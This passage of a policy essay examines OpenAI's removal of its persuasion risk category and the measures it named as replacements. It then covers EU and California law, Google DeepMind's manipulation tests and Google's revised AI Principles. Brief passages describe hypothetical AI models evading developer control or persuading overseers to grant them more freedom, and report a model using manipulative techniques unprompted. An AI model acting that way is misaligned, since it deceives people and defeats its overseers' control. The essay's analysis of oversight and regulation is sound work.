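OpenAI also looks for people who are misusing its models. In politics, it is mainly concerned with covert influence operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them. OpenAI has published reports on such cases since about early 2024, more than a year before it dropped the persuasion category.

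OpenAI's reports describe individual cases in some detail. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten, including a likely job scam from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) includes four covert influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned. The Russian case followed in August, when OpenAI banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

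OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it looks for patterns in how an actor behaves rather than judging model interactions in isolation. Operators often reveal these patterns themselves because they use ChatGPT for office work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The same accounts asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed how the operators tried to avoid detection.

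In a February 2026 case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent, which no test before release could have uncovered.

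OpenAI can only report the operations it finds, and nobody knows how many it misses. An operator who keeps work reports out of ChatGPT leaves investigators much less evidence. Some activity also takes place where OpenAI can't see it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its February report, notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. Investigators can learn from an account's prompts what someone tried to publish, but not whether it changed readers' minds.

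Even when these investigations succeed, they don't measure persuasive ability, which is their most serious limit as a replacement for the persuasion category. Automated logins, invented personas and careless paperwork would look much the same if the model behind them were twice as persuasive. And an organisation that argues its case openly, under its own name, isn't running a covert operation, however effective its chatbot is.

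### The three measures against the old category

| Point | Persuasion category (2023–2025) | Model Spec rule | Campaigning ban | Misuse investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A model's power to persuade, in text, speech and conversation | Political content aimed at a person or group | Mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure | Influence operations, scams and other abuse on OpenAI's services |
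| Trigger | A test result | A request that the model recognises as targeted | A breach that OpenAI detects | A suspicious pattern of use |
| Actor | OpenAI's testers, advisory group and leadership | The model | The customer | OpenAI's investigators |
| Strength | Firm limits on release and development | "Must not", though models sometimes fail | Firm for customers, discretionary for OpenAI | An announced practice with no minimum level of effort |
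| Disclosure | Ratings that OpenAI published in system cards | The text of the rule | The text of the rule | Cases that OpenAI chooses to publish |
| Consequence | No release above medium, no further development at critical except for safety | A refusal or an untargeted answer | Possible restrictions on an account | Banned accounts |
| Enforcement and revision | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

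The three measures work better together than separately. The Model Spec rule can stop a single targeted letter, the campaigning ban applies to large numbers of untargeted ones, and investigators may catch people who evade both. None of them provides for measuring a new model's persuasive power or for withholding a model because of it.

When OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025, it gave up one layer of protection and pointed to others it already had. The Model Spec rule and the investigations were both in place while the category existed. OpenAI could object that the category never led it to withhold a model, since no published rating went above medium. Today's rules have led it to refuse requests and ban accounts. That is a fair point about what the category achieved in practice, although the medium ratings did prompt closer monitoring.

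The second version of OpenAI's framework dropped persuasion as a Tracked Category and also loosened the conditions for releasing risky models. Fortune reported that under this version OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. These looser conditions would have applied to persuasion had it remained a Tracked Category. Dropping it therefore removed a required test, a published result and a formal decision about safeguards, but the flat ban on releasing models above medium risk would have ended anyway.

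OpenAI still issues system cards, so the loss of the published result is easy to overlook. The company may include a persuasion test in any of them, but its framework no longer requires one. The political bias test it published in October 2025 does not replace a persuasion test. It measured whether a model's answers lean to one side, and a model that is balanced by default can still be extremely persuasive when someone instructs it to argue.

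### How persuasive models have become

Outside researchers have continued to measure AI persuasion, which OpenAI no longer promises to do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

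Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information, faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In the final experiment, the AI was about three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

The old medium level included a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and world championship debaters are a much higher standard. It is debatable whether beating them one at a time in text amounts to matching a "country-wide change agent," since such a figure also needs an audience and its trust. The beta framework would have required OpenAI to decide that question about its own models and record the answer as a rating, which its current framework does not require.

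Other experiments suggest that the effects can last and can extend to behaviour. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a fixed message written by AI, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained. OpenAI's own voice experiment with GPT-4o had found almost no effect left after a week, but it measured party preference, which may be harder to shift than a view on one issue. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on political behaviour as well as on attitudes.

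There is also evidence that ordinary use is fairly harmless. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which models persuaded people when instructed to argue for a side but had no detectable effect when they only provided information. The pooled effect was 3.5 percentage points, compared with the 0.7 points that earlier research found for the effect of campaign advertisements on vote choice. This supports OpenAI's decision to focus on what people ask models to do.

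OpenAI's rules cover open argument about an issue least, though. A chatbot that argues about a tax without naming a candidate, a party or a ballot measure is not clearly campaigning. If it gives every user the same arguments, it isn't targeting anyone, and if its operator is open about who runs it, it isn't covert. The red line against "scaled" manipulation might apply, but only if honest argument can count as manipulation, and most people would say it can't.

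### Testing before release and monitoring after it

OpenAI may prefer to monitor persuasion after release because it doubted its own tests, which could not capture how campaigns personalise, spread and repeat their messages. Monitoring lets investigators observe real operators using real accounts, and it continues as tactics change, whereas a test before release happens once.

For propaganda and scams, this is a good argument. The harm depends heavily on the organisation behind the messages, and many operations can be recognised by their methods however well their messages are written. Banning accounts may come too late for some victims, but it can stop an operation before it reaches many people, and publishing the case helps other companies spot the same operators.

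The argument is weaker as a reason to stop testing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that conversations with a model shifted opinions and that part of the effect lasted a month, so the easily tested part of persuasion may be more important than OpenAI supposed. A test can also be useful without predicting everything. Drug regulators, for example, require trials before approving a drug and then watch for side effects that the trials missed.

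Monitoring also can't detect a sudden jump in persuasive ability before a model is released. If a new model could talk most people into acting against their own interests, investigators would learn this only after people had started using it that way, and perhaps not then, since their methods don't measure persuasive power. They could ban the accounts they found, but OpenAI would already have released the model. If people could run it on their own computers, banning accounts would not stop them from using it.

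Testing a model's persuasiveness before release is demanding but feasible. OpenAI had already measured changes of opinion in its experiments on GPT-4o, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since done so on a larger scale. Outside researchers can repeat such work on any public model, but they need early access to finish in time to influence a release, and only the developer can give them that.

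## Whether European and Californian law cover what OpenAI dropped

OpenAI can rewrite nearly all the measures it named as replacements for persuasion testing. A law would be harder to undo, and two legal regimes for advanced AI have taken effect since OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. European rules require developers to assess manipulation as a risk, while California's statute mostly omits it. OpenAI addresses both in a May 2026 document that lists harmful manipulation as a risk but doesn't define how manipulative a model would have to be to count as too manipulative.

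OpenAI could not have cited either regime when it removed the category, because the EU Code of Practice came out that July and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. If the law now covers persuasion, that is luck rather than something OpenAI arranged.

### What the EU Code requires on manipulation

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", but it states this duty in general terms and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, as the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the Act's obligations.

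The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few people who make high-stakes decisions. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess this risk and three others: loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

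For manipulation, a signatory has to do the following:

1. **Identify** how the harm could come about. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that signatories must write scenarios showing how each risk could arise in the real world.
2. **Analyse** the risk, by testing the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Set tiers** of capability that it can measure, including at least one that the model has not reached.
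4. **Mitigate** the risk if it is unacceptable, and repeat the assessment until it is acceptable.
5. **Report** the results to the EU's AI Office, with the reasons for releasing the model.

The third step matters most here. For some systemic risks, a signatory may use other criteria if capability tiers don't suit the risk. The Code does not allow this for the four risks that every signatory must assess. Manipulation is one of them, so a signatory can't avoid setting tiers for it by arguing that it is too vague.

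These duties come closer to the old persuasion category than anything OpenAI named in April 2025, since they combine a test before release with a threshold and a consequence. They are weaker than that category because each company chooses its own tiers and could set them very high, and because the full report goes to the AI Office, whereas OpenAI used to publish its persuasion ratings.

OpenAI signed the Code, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company "contributed to and endorsed" the Code. The post has a section on cybersecurity but does not mention manipulation.

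The Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is still unclear how strictly it will read the Code on a risk that is hard to measure.

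The one clue to the AI Office's thinking comes from a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, where it discussed how information on the real-world use of models could support risk assessments. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, such information could complement pre-release evaluations. The AI Office evidently sees value in monitoring use, which is how OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation, but as an addition to those evaluations rather than a replacement for them.

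The AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban resembles OpenAI's own usage rules. Regulators can use it against a manipulative product, but it doesn't require anyone to assess how persuasive a new model is.

### What counts as a catastrophe in California

SB 53 is a narrower law. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. SB 53 requires the most advanced developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents.

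Nearly everything depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk". Under California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

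- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A covert campaign to swing an election meets none of these conditions, because people would be directing the model and the damage would be to a political process. The statute therefore does not cover the "high" level of OpenAI's old category, which was mainly about elections, or most of the "critical" level. A model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would count only if it also caused mass casualties or huge losses in one of the listed ways.

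The law's definition of a catastrophe covers some manipulation. The statute counts theft by false pretences as theft, so an unsupervised model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident would cause a catastrophe in the legal sense. So would a model that talked its overseers into giving it more freedom and then caused dozens of deaths. OpenAI's old MakeMePay test measured a very modest version of the first ability by having a model try to con another model out of $100.

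SB 53's narrow scope was deliberate. A committee analysis for the California Assembly records that amendments folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk". They also added exemptions for information already publicly available in much the same form, for falls in share value, and for lawful activity of the federal government. SB 53 therefore can't replace the persuasion category, though a legislature worried about pandemics and attacks on infrastructure might reasonably leave propaganda to other laws.

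Only California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. The statute does not require outside audits. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This makes any promise to run an internal test hard to enforce, because a reporter is unlikely to notice that a test didn't happen.

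### Manipulation in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second safety framework alongside its Preparedness Framework. The new framework is the one that California's SB 53 requires, and in Europe it serves as the public summary of a fuller safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the Code.

Harmful manipulation is one of the four systemic risks. OpenAI defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The Code's definition is similar, but it also includes beliefs and names persuasion as one of the means. OpenAI's examples are organised campaigns, which its misuse investigators already look for. A chatbot that openly changes millions of people's minds fits the Code's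 wording better than OpenAI's.

OpenAI names manipulation as a risk but does much less about it than about cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for those three, but says it is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" to manipulation. It adds that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best dealt with by measures like monitoring after release rather than by evaluating models beforehand.

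The same gap appears in the risk tiers. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN threats and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier can do. Under "Harmful manipulation", OpenAI provides a single paragraph. It calls its approach "exploratory" and writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research", although it has not described a tier.

OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, so the parts of its procedure that depend on tiers do not cover it. OpenAI's tests before release are meant to show whether a model has reached a new tier. When OpenAI decides whether to accept a risk, it reviews the tiers for that risk and adds a safety margin. It may also ask outsiders to stress-test the safeguards of a model that is approaching a new tier. OpenAI's general promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable still applies on paper, but nobody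 outside the company can tell how much manipulation it would find unacceptable.

OpenAI attributes its exploratory approach to the "nascency" of manipulation as a systemic risk. The science is young, but OpenAI had a four-level scale for persuasion in December 2023 and later published ratings for several models, so it offers less on the subject in 2026 than it did in 2023. It also published its tiers for loss of control, even though it describes them as exploratory, except for those that concern AI self-improvement.

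The announcement helps explain the gap. In it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. OpenAI could copy its existing thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons almost word for word, but it no longer had one for manipulation.

### Whether the new framework restores the category or meets the Code

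The Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again and includes a commitment to keep working on it, but it doesn't restore the persuasion category, with its rating and its rule that a high rating stops a release. In substance, manipulation now has roughly the status it would have had if OpenAI had made it a Research Category in April 2025.

That is still an improvement on leaving the subject out. OpenAI has now accepted in an official document that manipulation is a systemic risk, and it would have to publish a justification for any material change to that position. The new document also sets a much lower bar for severity. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework covers risks of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower bar makes it harder to argue that persuasion is not severe enough to track.

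The Code sets its own requirements, regardless of what OpenAI's old category contained. Judging by the public text, OpenAI falls short of at least two of them. It does not estimate the probability and severity of harm from manipulation, and it has no capability tiers for manipulation. OpenAI may be right that monitoring is better than testing for influence operations, but the Code requires both.

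OpenAI could answer that the full European framework, which the AI Office can see but the public can't, may contain tiers that the summary omits. This would be surprising, since a company with measurable tiers would have little reason to tell the public that its approach was exploratory. OpenAI may also test particular models for manipulation and include the results in those models' reports without having promised to do so.

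A better answer is that the Code calls for state-of-the-art methods, and the state of the art for manipulation is poor. A company can't be blamed for not using a method that doesn't exist, but how far this excuses OpenAI depends on what other developers have managed.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a Critical Capability Level for manipulation, its term for a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

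The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the threshold. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes situations by interacting with them, and if severe additional harm can reasonably be expected as a result. Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, apart from some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It also sets a lower "alert threshold", meant to warn the company before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the critical level, the company must prepare a safety case and can release the model only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable.

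Google DeepMind shares OpenAI's doubts and, in very similar words, calls its own approach exploratory and the research nascent. It also thinks that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, which resembles OpenAI's reasons for removing persuasion. But Google DeepMind concludes only that very costly security against theft of the model would not be justified, and it still tests for the ability to manipulate.

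Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in the UK. Some talked to a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them of a given position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers recorded people's opinions before and after, and whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

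Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but it did no better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did not come near the alert threshold. In a separate automated test, it used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when nobody had told it to persuade anyone. The company found no evidence that this made it more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour.

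Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief compared with the baseline that did not use AI, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If, for example, 20 percent of the people who read flashcards changed their view, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47 percent of those who talked to the chatbot did. That seems a large effect, but the company reports that it did not reach the alert threshold. The model card doesn't state what odds ratio would.

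Google DeepMind's tests compare models with flashcards, which are a low standard. OpenAI's old scale used a more informative comparison, with human persuaders. Google DeepMind also defines its critical level with words such as "substantially" and "severe", which leave the company a lot of discretion. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework more generally for not explaining who can block a release or when the company would involve outside experts.

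Even so, the work weakens the argument that nobody knows how to test for manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with over 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India, on subjects including investment decisions and dietary supplements. The models were least effective at manipulating participants on health topics, and success in one area did not predict success in another. Google DeepMind released everything other researchers need to run the same kind of study.

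OpenAI could use those materials. It might reply that the tests still don't track the potential for severe harm closely enough to meet its own criterion, and King grants that laboratory behaviour does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. That would be a fair reason not to rely on the tests alone, but the Code requires signatories to use the best methods available, and these tests are now available. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also reports an assessment of manipulation, in a section alongside those on CBRN threats and cybersecurity.

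| | OpenAI's old category | EU Code | OpenAI's 2026 framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Four levels of persuasive ability | Measurable tiers that each company sets | None for manipulation | One exploratory level, with an earlier alert |
| Test before release | Required | Required | Not promised for manipulation | Required for new frontier models |
| Where results go | OpenAI published ratings in system cards | AI Office | AI Office and system cards, for whatever OpenAI assesses | Public reports and model cards |
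| If the risk is too high | No release above medium | No release until the risk is acceptable | No release, but with no stated limit for manipulation | No release until internal reviewers accept the remaining risk |

### Which of OpenAI's promises have legal force

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. A company therefore decides which of its promises the state can enforce when it chooses which document will serve as that framework. OpenAI chose the Frontier Governance Framework. The Preparedness Framework, which used to include the persuasion category and still contains OpenAI's most demanding promises, remains voluntary.

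The new framework overlaps with OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework but omits some of its promises. The new framework's highest tier for cyberattacks describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework defines its "critical" level in almost the same way, and OpenAI promises there to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The new framework attaches no such promise to that tier. It restricts the deployment of models whose risk is unacceptable, and allows OpenAI to approve a model for continued development if the risk is acceptable.

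The rule about competitors is another example. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge this publicly and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. The new framework, which OpenAI has to follow in California, has no equivalent rule. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards without acknowledging it publicly, it would violate the Preparedness Framework but not necessarily the new one.

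SB 53 gives the Preparedness Framework some indirect legal weight by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever the statements appear. OpenAI would risk violating the law if it claimed to follow the framework on biological weapons while ignoring it. But the prohibition concerns deception, so it would not stop OpenAI from openly abandoning a voluntary promise.

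OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping two documents. It says the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond current legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently. Companies might also make fewer ambitious promises if every one exposed them to penalties. The GovAI author nevertheless thinks the separation was unnecessary, both at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which also has a compliance document. The author tentatively welcomes that Google DeepMind appears to have kept to a single framework.

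In California, the choice of document makes little difference for manipulation. OpenAI no longer promises in the Preparedness Framework to test for persuasion, and the new document contains hardly any commitments on the subject that it could break. OpenAI could also argue that it included the passages on manipulation for European purposes, since SB 53 covers only what it defines as catastrophic risks.

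In Europe, the duties come from the AI Act and the Code, so vague wording in its own policy doesn't protect a company. A developer that promises to do very little about manipulation may be failing to comply with EU rules, even though it would have little to violate in California. Any legal pressure on OpenAI to resume persuasion testing is therefore likely to come from the European Commission.

### The Florida and California bills

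The state legislation that OpenAI mentioned when it removed the persuasion category was about provenance, meaning where content came from and whether AI made it. OpenAI linked to one bill in Florida and one in California in the Preparedness Framework.

Neither bill became law. California's AB 3211 would have required AI companies to mark the content their systems generate and large platforms to label it. It passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate, and it lapsed when the legislative session ended in 2024, months before OpenAI cited it. Florida's bill 369, from the 2025 session, was still pending when OpenAI cited it but failed soon afterward.

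Other laws now serve some of the same purposes. California's SB 942, signed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in images, video and audio. The EU AI Act also has rules on marking AI-generated content, and OpenAI has endorsed a European code of practice on how to follow them. These laws may well help people recognise a faked recording of a politician.

The labelling rules do much less about persuasion in a conversation. People who use a chatbot usually know they are talking to a machine, and a label would not make its arguments less effective. SB 942 does not cover text. In its July 2026 post on Europe, OpenAI acknowledges that provenance data can be lost and that labels may not survive when content moves between platforms. It is still working on ways to mark text, where researchers have found AI to be more persuasive than expert humans.

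## Google's AI Principles and the appeal to international law

In February 2025, Google replaced its list of things it would not do with AI, including building weapons, with three general principles. It appealed to international law when it made the change. The EU and California can fine an AI developer that breaks their rules, but international law seldom allows this because most of it binds governments.

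### The 2018 list and Project Maven

The list came out of a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop the work, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. Dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven objectives for AI and four kinds of application that Google would "not design or deploy":

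- technologies likely to cause "overall harm", with the proviso that Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it
- weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- technologies for surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights"

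The principles left Google a lot of discretion, though Pichai called them "concrete standards". The company said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The phrase "principal purpose" also allowed Google to sell armies general-purpose software. Google judged its own compliance, and Pichai said it would adapt its approach over time.

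The pledge on weapons was firm in one respect, though. It applied whether or not the customer had a legal right to the weapon.

### What the 2025 text changed

Google published its new *AI Principles* on 4 February 2025. They consist of three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) with a few bullet points under each, and contain no list of excluded uses.

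Google's 2025 principles mention international law once, in a bullet point on "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". Google promises to implement these to "align with" users' goals, social responsibility, and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Under the 2018 list, a conflict with those legal and human rights principles was a reason not to build something. The 2025 text makes them one of three unranked things that Google's internal procedures should take into account. A military customer's goals could easily conflict with human rights law, and the new text doesn't specify which should prevail or what Google would do.

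Google kept more of its commitment to weigh harms against benefits. It still commits to developing AI where the likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks", which is close to the proviso in the old item on overall harm. The weapons pledge has no counterpart. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks company policies, found the "align with" wording still in place in September 2026 and had recorded no change by its last capture on 21 October.

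### Google's reasons and the replacements it named

James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown since 2018 from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology as pervasive as mobile phones. In the meantime, the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and individual democracies had produced common standards. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They said that "democracies should lead" and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

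The spread of common standards is a sensible reason to revise a document from 2018, when companies had few outside standards to follow. But those standards mostly cover how to identify and manage risks. Manyika and Hassabis cite the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary and would not determine whether Google should help build a missile. The argument about competition is relevant to that decision because it is a reason to do more work for democratic governments, including their armed forces.

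Manyika and Hassabis never mention the deleted list, so they don't state outright that something else covers it. They do say that Google's work will "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and that the company still has product policies and terms of use "that contain prohibitions like illegal use of our services". The promise in their blog post is stronger than the one in the Principles, because "stay consistent with" is a stronger phrase than "align with" and because it applies to Google's research and applications themselves, whereas "align with" applies to the oversight.

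The terms of use add little on this point, because a ban on illegal use excludes nothing that the law allows. Governments can also negotiate their own contracts with Google, as the Pentagon has done. How much of the old list still applies therefore depends mainly on what the law prohibits and whom it binds.

### Whom international law binds

Two bodies of law are relevant. Humanitarian law governs the conduct of war and requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harming civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Human rights treaties govern what states owe people in both peace and war, including respect for their privacy.

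Governments sign these treaties and have the main duties under them, but humanitarian law can also apply to a company's staff. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2024) tells businesses that this law "directly binds all individuals whose activities are sufficiently connected to an armed conflict". Companies and their managers can face civil or criminal liability, even for complicity in others' violations. An engineer who knowingly helped an army bomb a hospital could not use the fact that Google never signed the Geneva Conventions as a defence.

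This is a real constraint that existed before 2018, but it is hard to enforce. The ICRC explains that most of these liabilities arise under national law and that national authorities enforce them. A case against a supplier to the US military would therefore depend largely on American prosecutors and courts, who would need evidence that a violation occurred and that the company contributed to it. If the operation is classified, outsiders may never get that evidence.

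Human rights treaties bind companies less directly. They oblige states to respect rights and to protect people from abuses by others, and they normally apply to a business only through the laws its government passes. The United States ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1992, but declared that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, and it has long maintained that the treaty does not apply to its conduct abroad. Many other governments and UN bodies disagree. A company that promises to align with human rights law would have to decide whose interpretation to follow, and Google's Principles do not specify one.

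### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, address companies directly. Under them, a company should adopt a human rights policy, investigate the harm it might cause or contribute to, prevent or reduce that harm, and help put right what it has done wrong. The principles also cover harm that a customer does with the company's products. A company that cannot influence such a customer should consider ending the relationship. Under the principles, companies should also respect humanitarian law in wartime.

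These standards are demanding for a military supplier, which would need to find out what the army does with its software. The "due diligence" in Google's 2025 text resembles them. In that respect the new version improves on the old list, which did not describe a process for investigating harm. A thorough investigation could uncover dangers in a contract that the old wording allowed.

However, nobody can force Google to carry one out. The Guiding Principles create no new legal obligations, and no court or UN body can penalise a company for ignoring them. France has turned some of the same ideas into law for its largest companies, but the United States has no general equivalent. Google doesn't promise in its AI Principles to publish what it learns about a given contract, so outsiders can't check the quality of its due diligence.

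### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides a check on new weapons before anyone uses them. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

The weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the closest thing in law to Google's promise not to design weapons, but government lawyers carry out the review and need not publish it. They assess whether a weapon is legal, and once they decide it is, Article 36 gives a supplier no reason to decline the work. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, and its military reviews new weapons under its own policy, which it can change.

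It is also unclear how much of Google's work a weapons review would cover. A drone that picks its own targets is plainly a weapon, but states and lawyers disagree about when decision-support software counts as a means or method of warfare. Such software includes language models that summarise intelligence reports or suggest which buildings to strike. An army might buy a model for paperwork and later use it to help choose targets, without ever treating it as a new weapon.

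### The talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2025) notes that the general rules of humanitarian law apply to any use of force, so they still cover these weapons. But these rules do not specify how much control a person must keep over an attack. Neither does the EU AI Act, which excludes military applications.

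Governments tried to start work on a treaty on autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states supported such a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relayed a Guardian report.

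The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a large majority was not enough. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, but blames the United States as well as Russia. Early on 21 November the parties settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding. A group of experts will keep drafting until 2028 and recommend what legal force the text should have, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

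Google's reference to "widely accepted principles" is weakest on weapons, the subject on which its old pledge was most specific. Around a hundred governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not yet agreed on what those rules should require.

### Lawful work that the old list excluded

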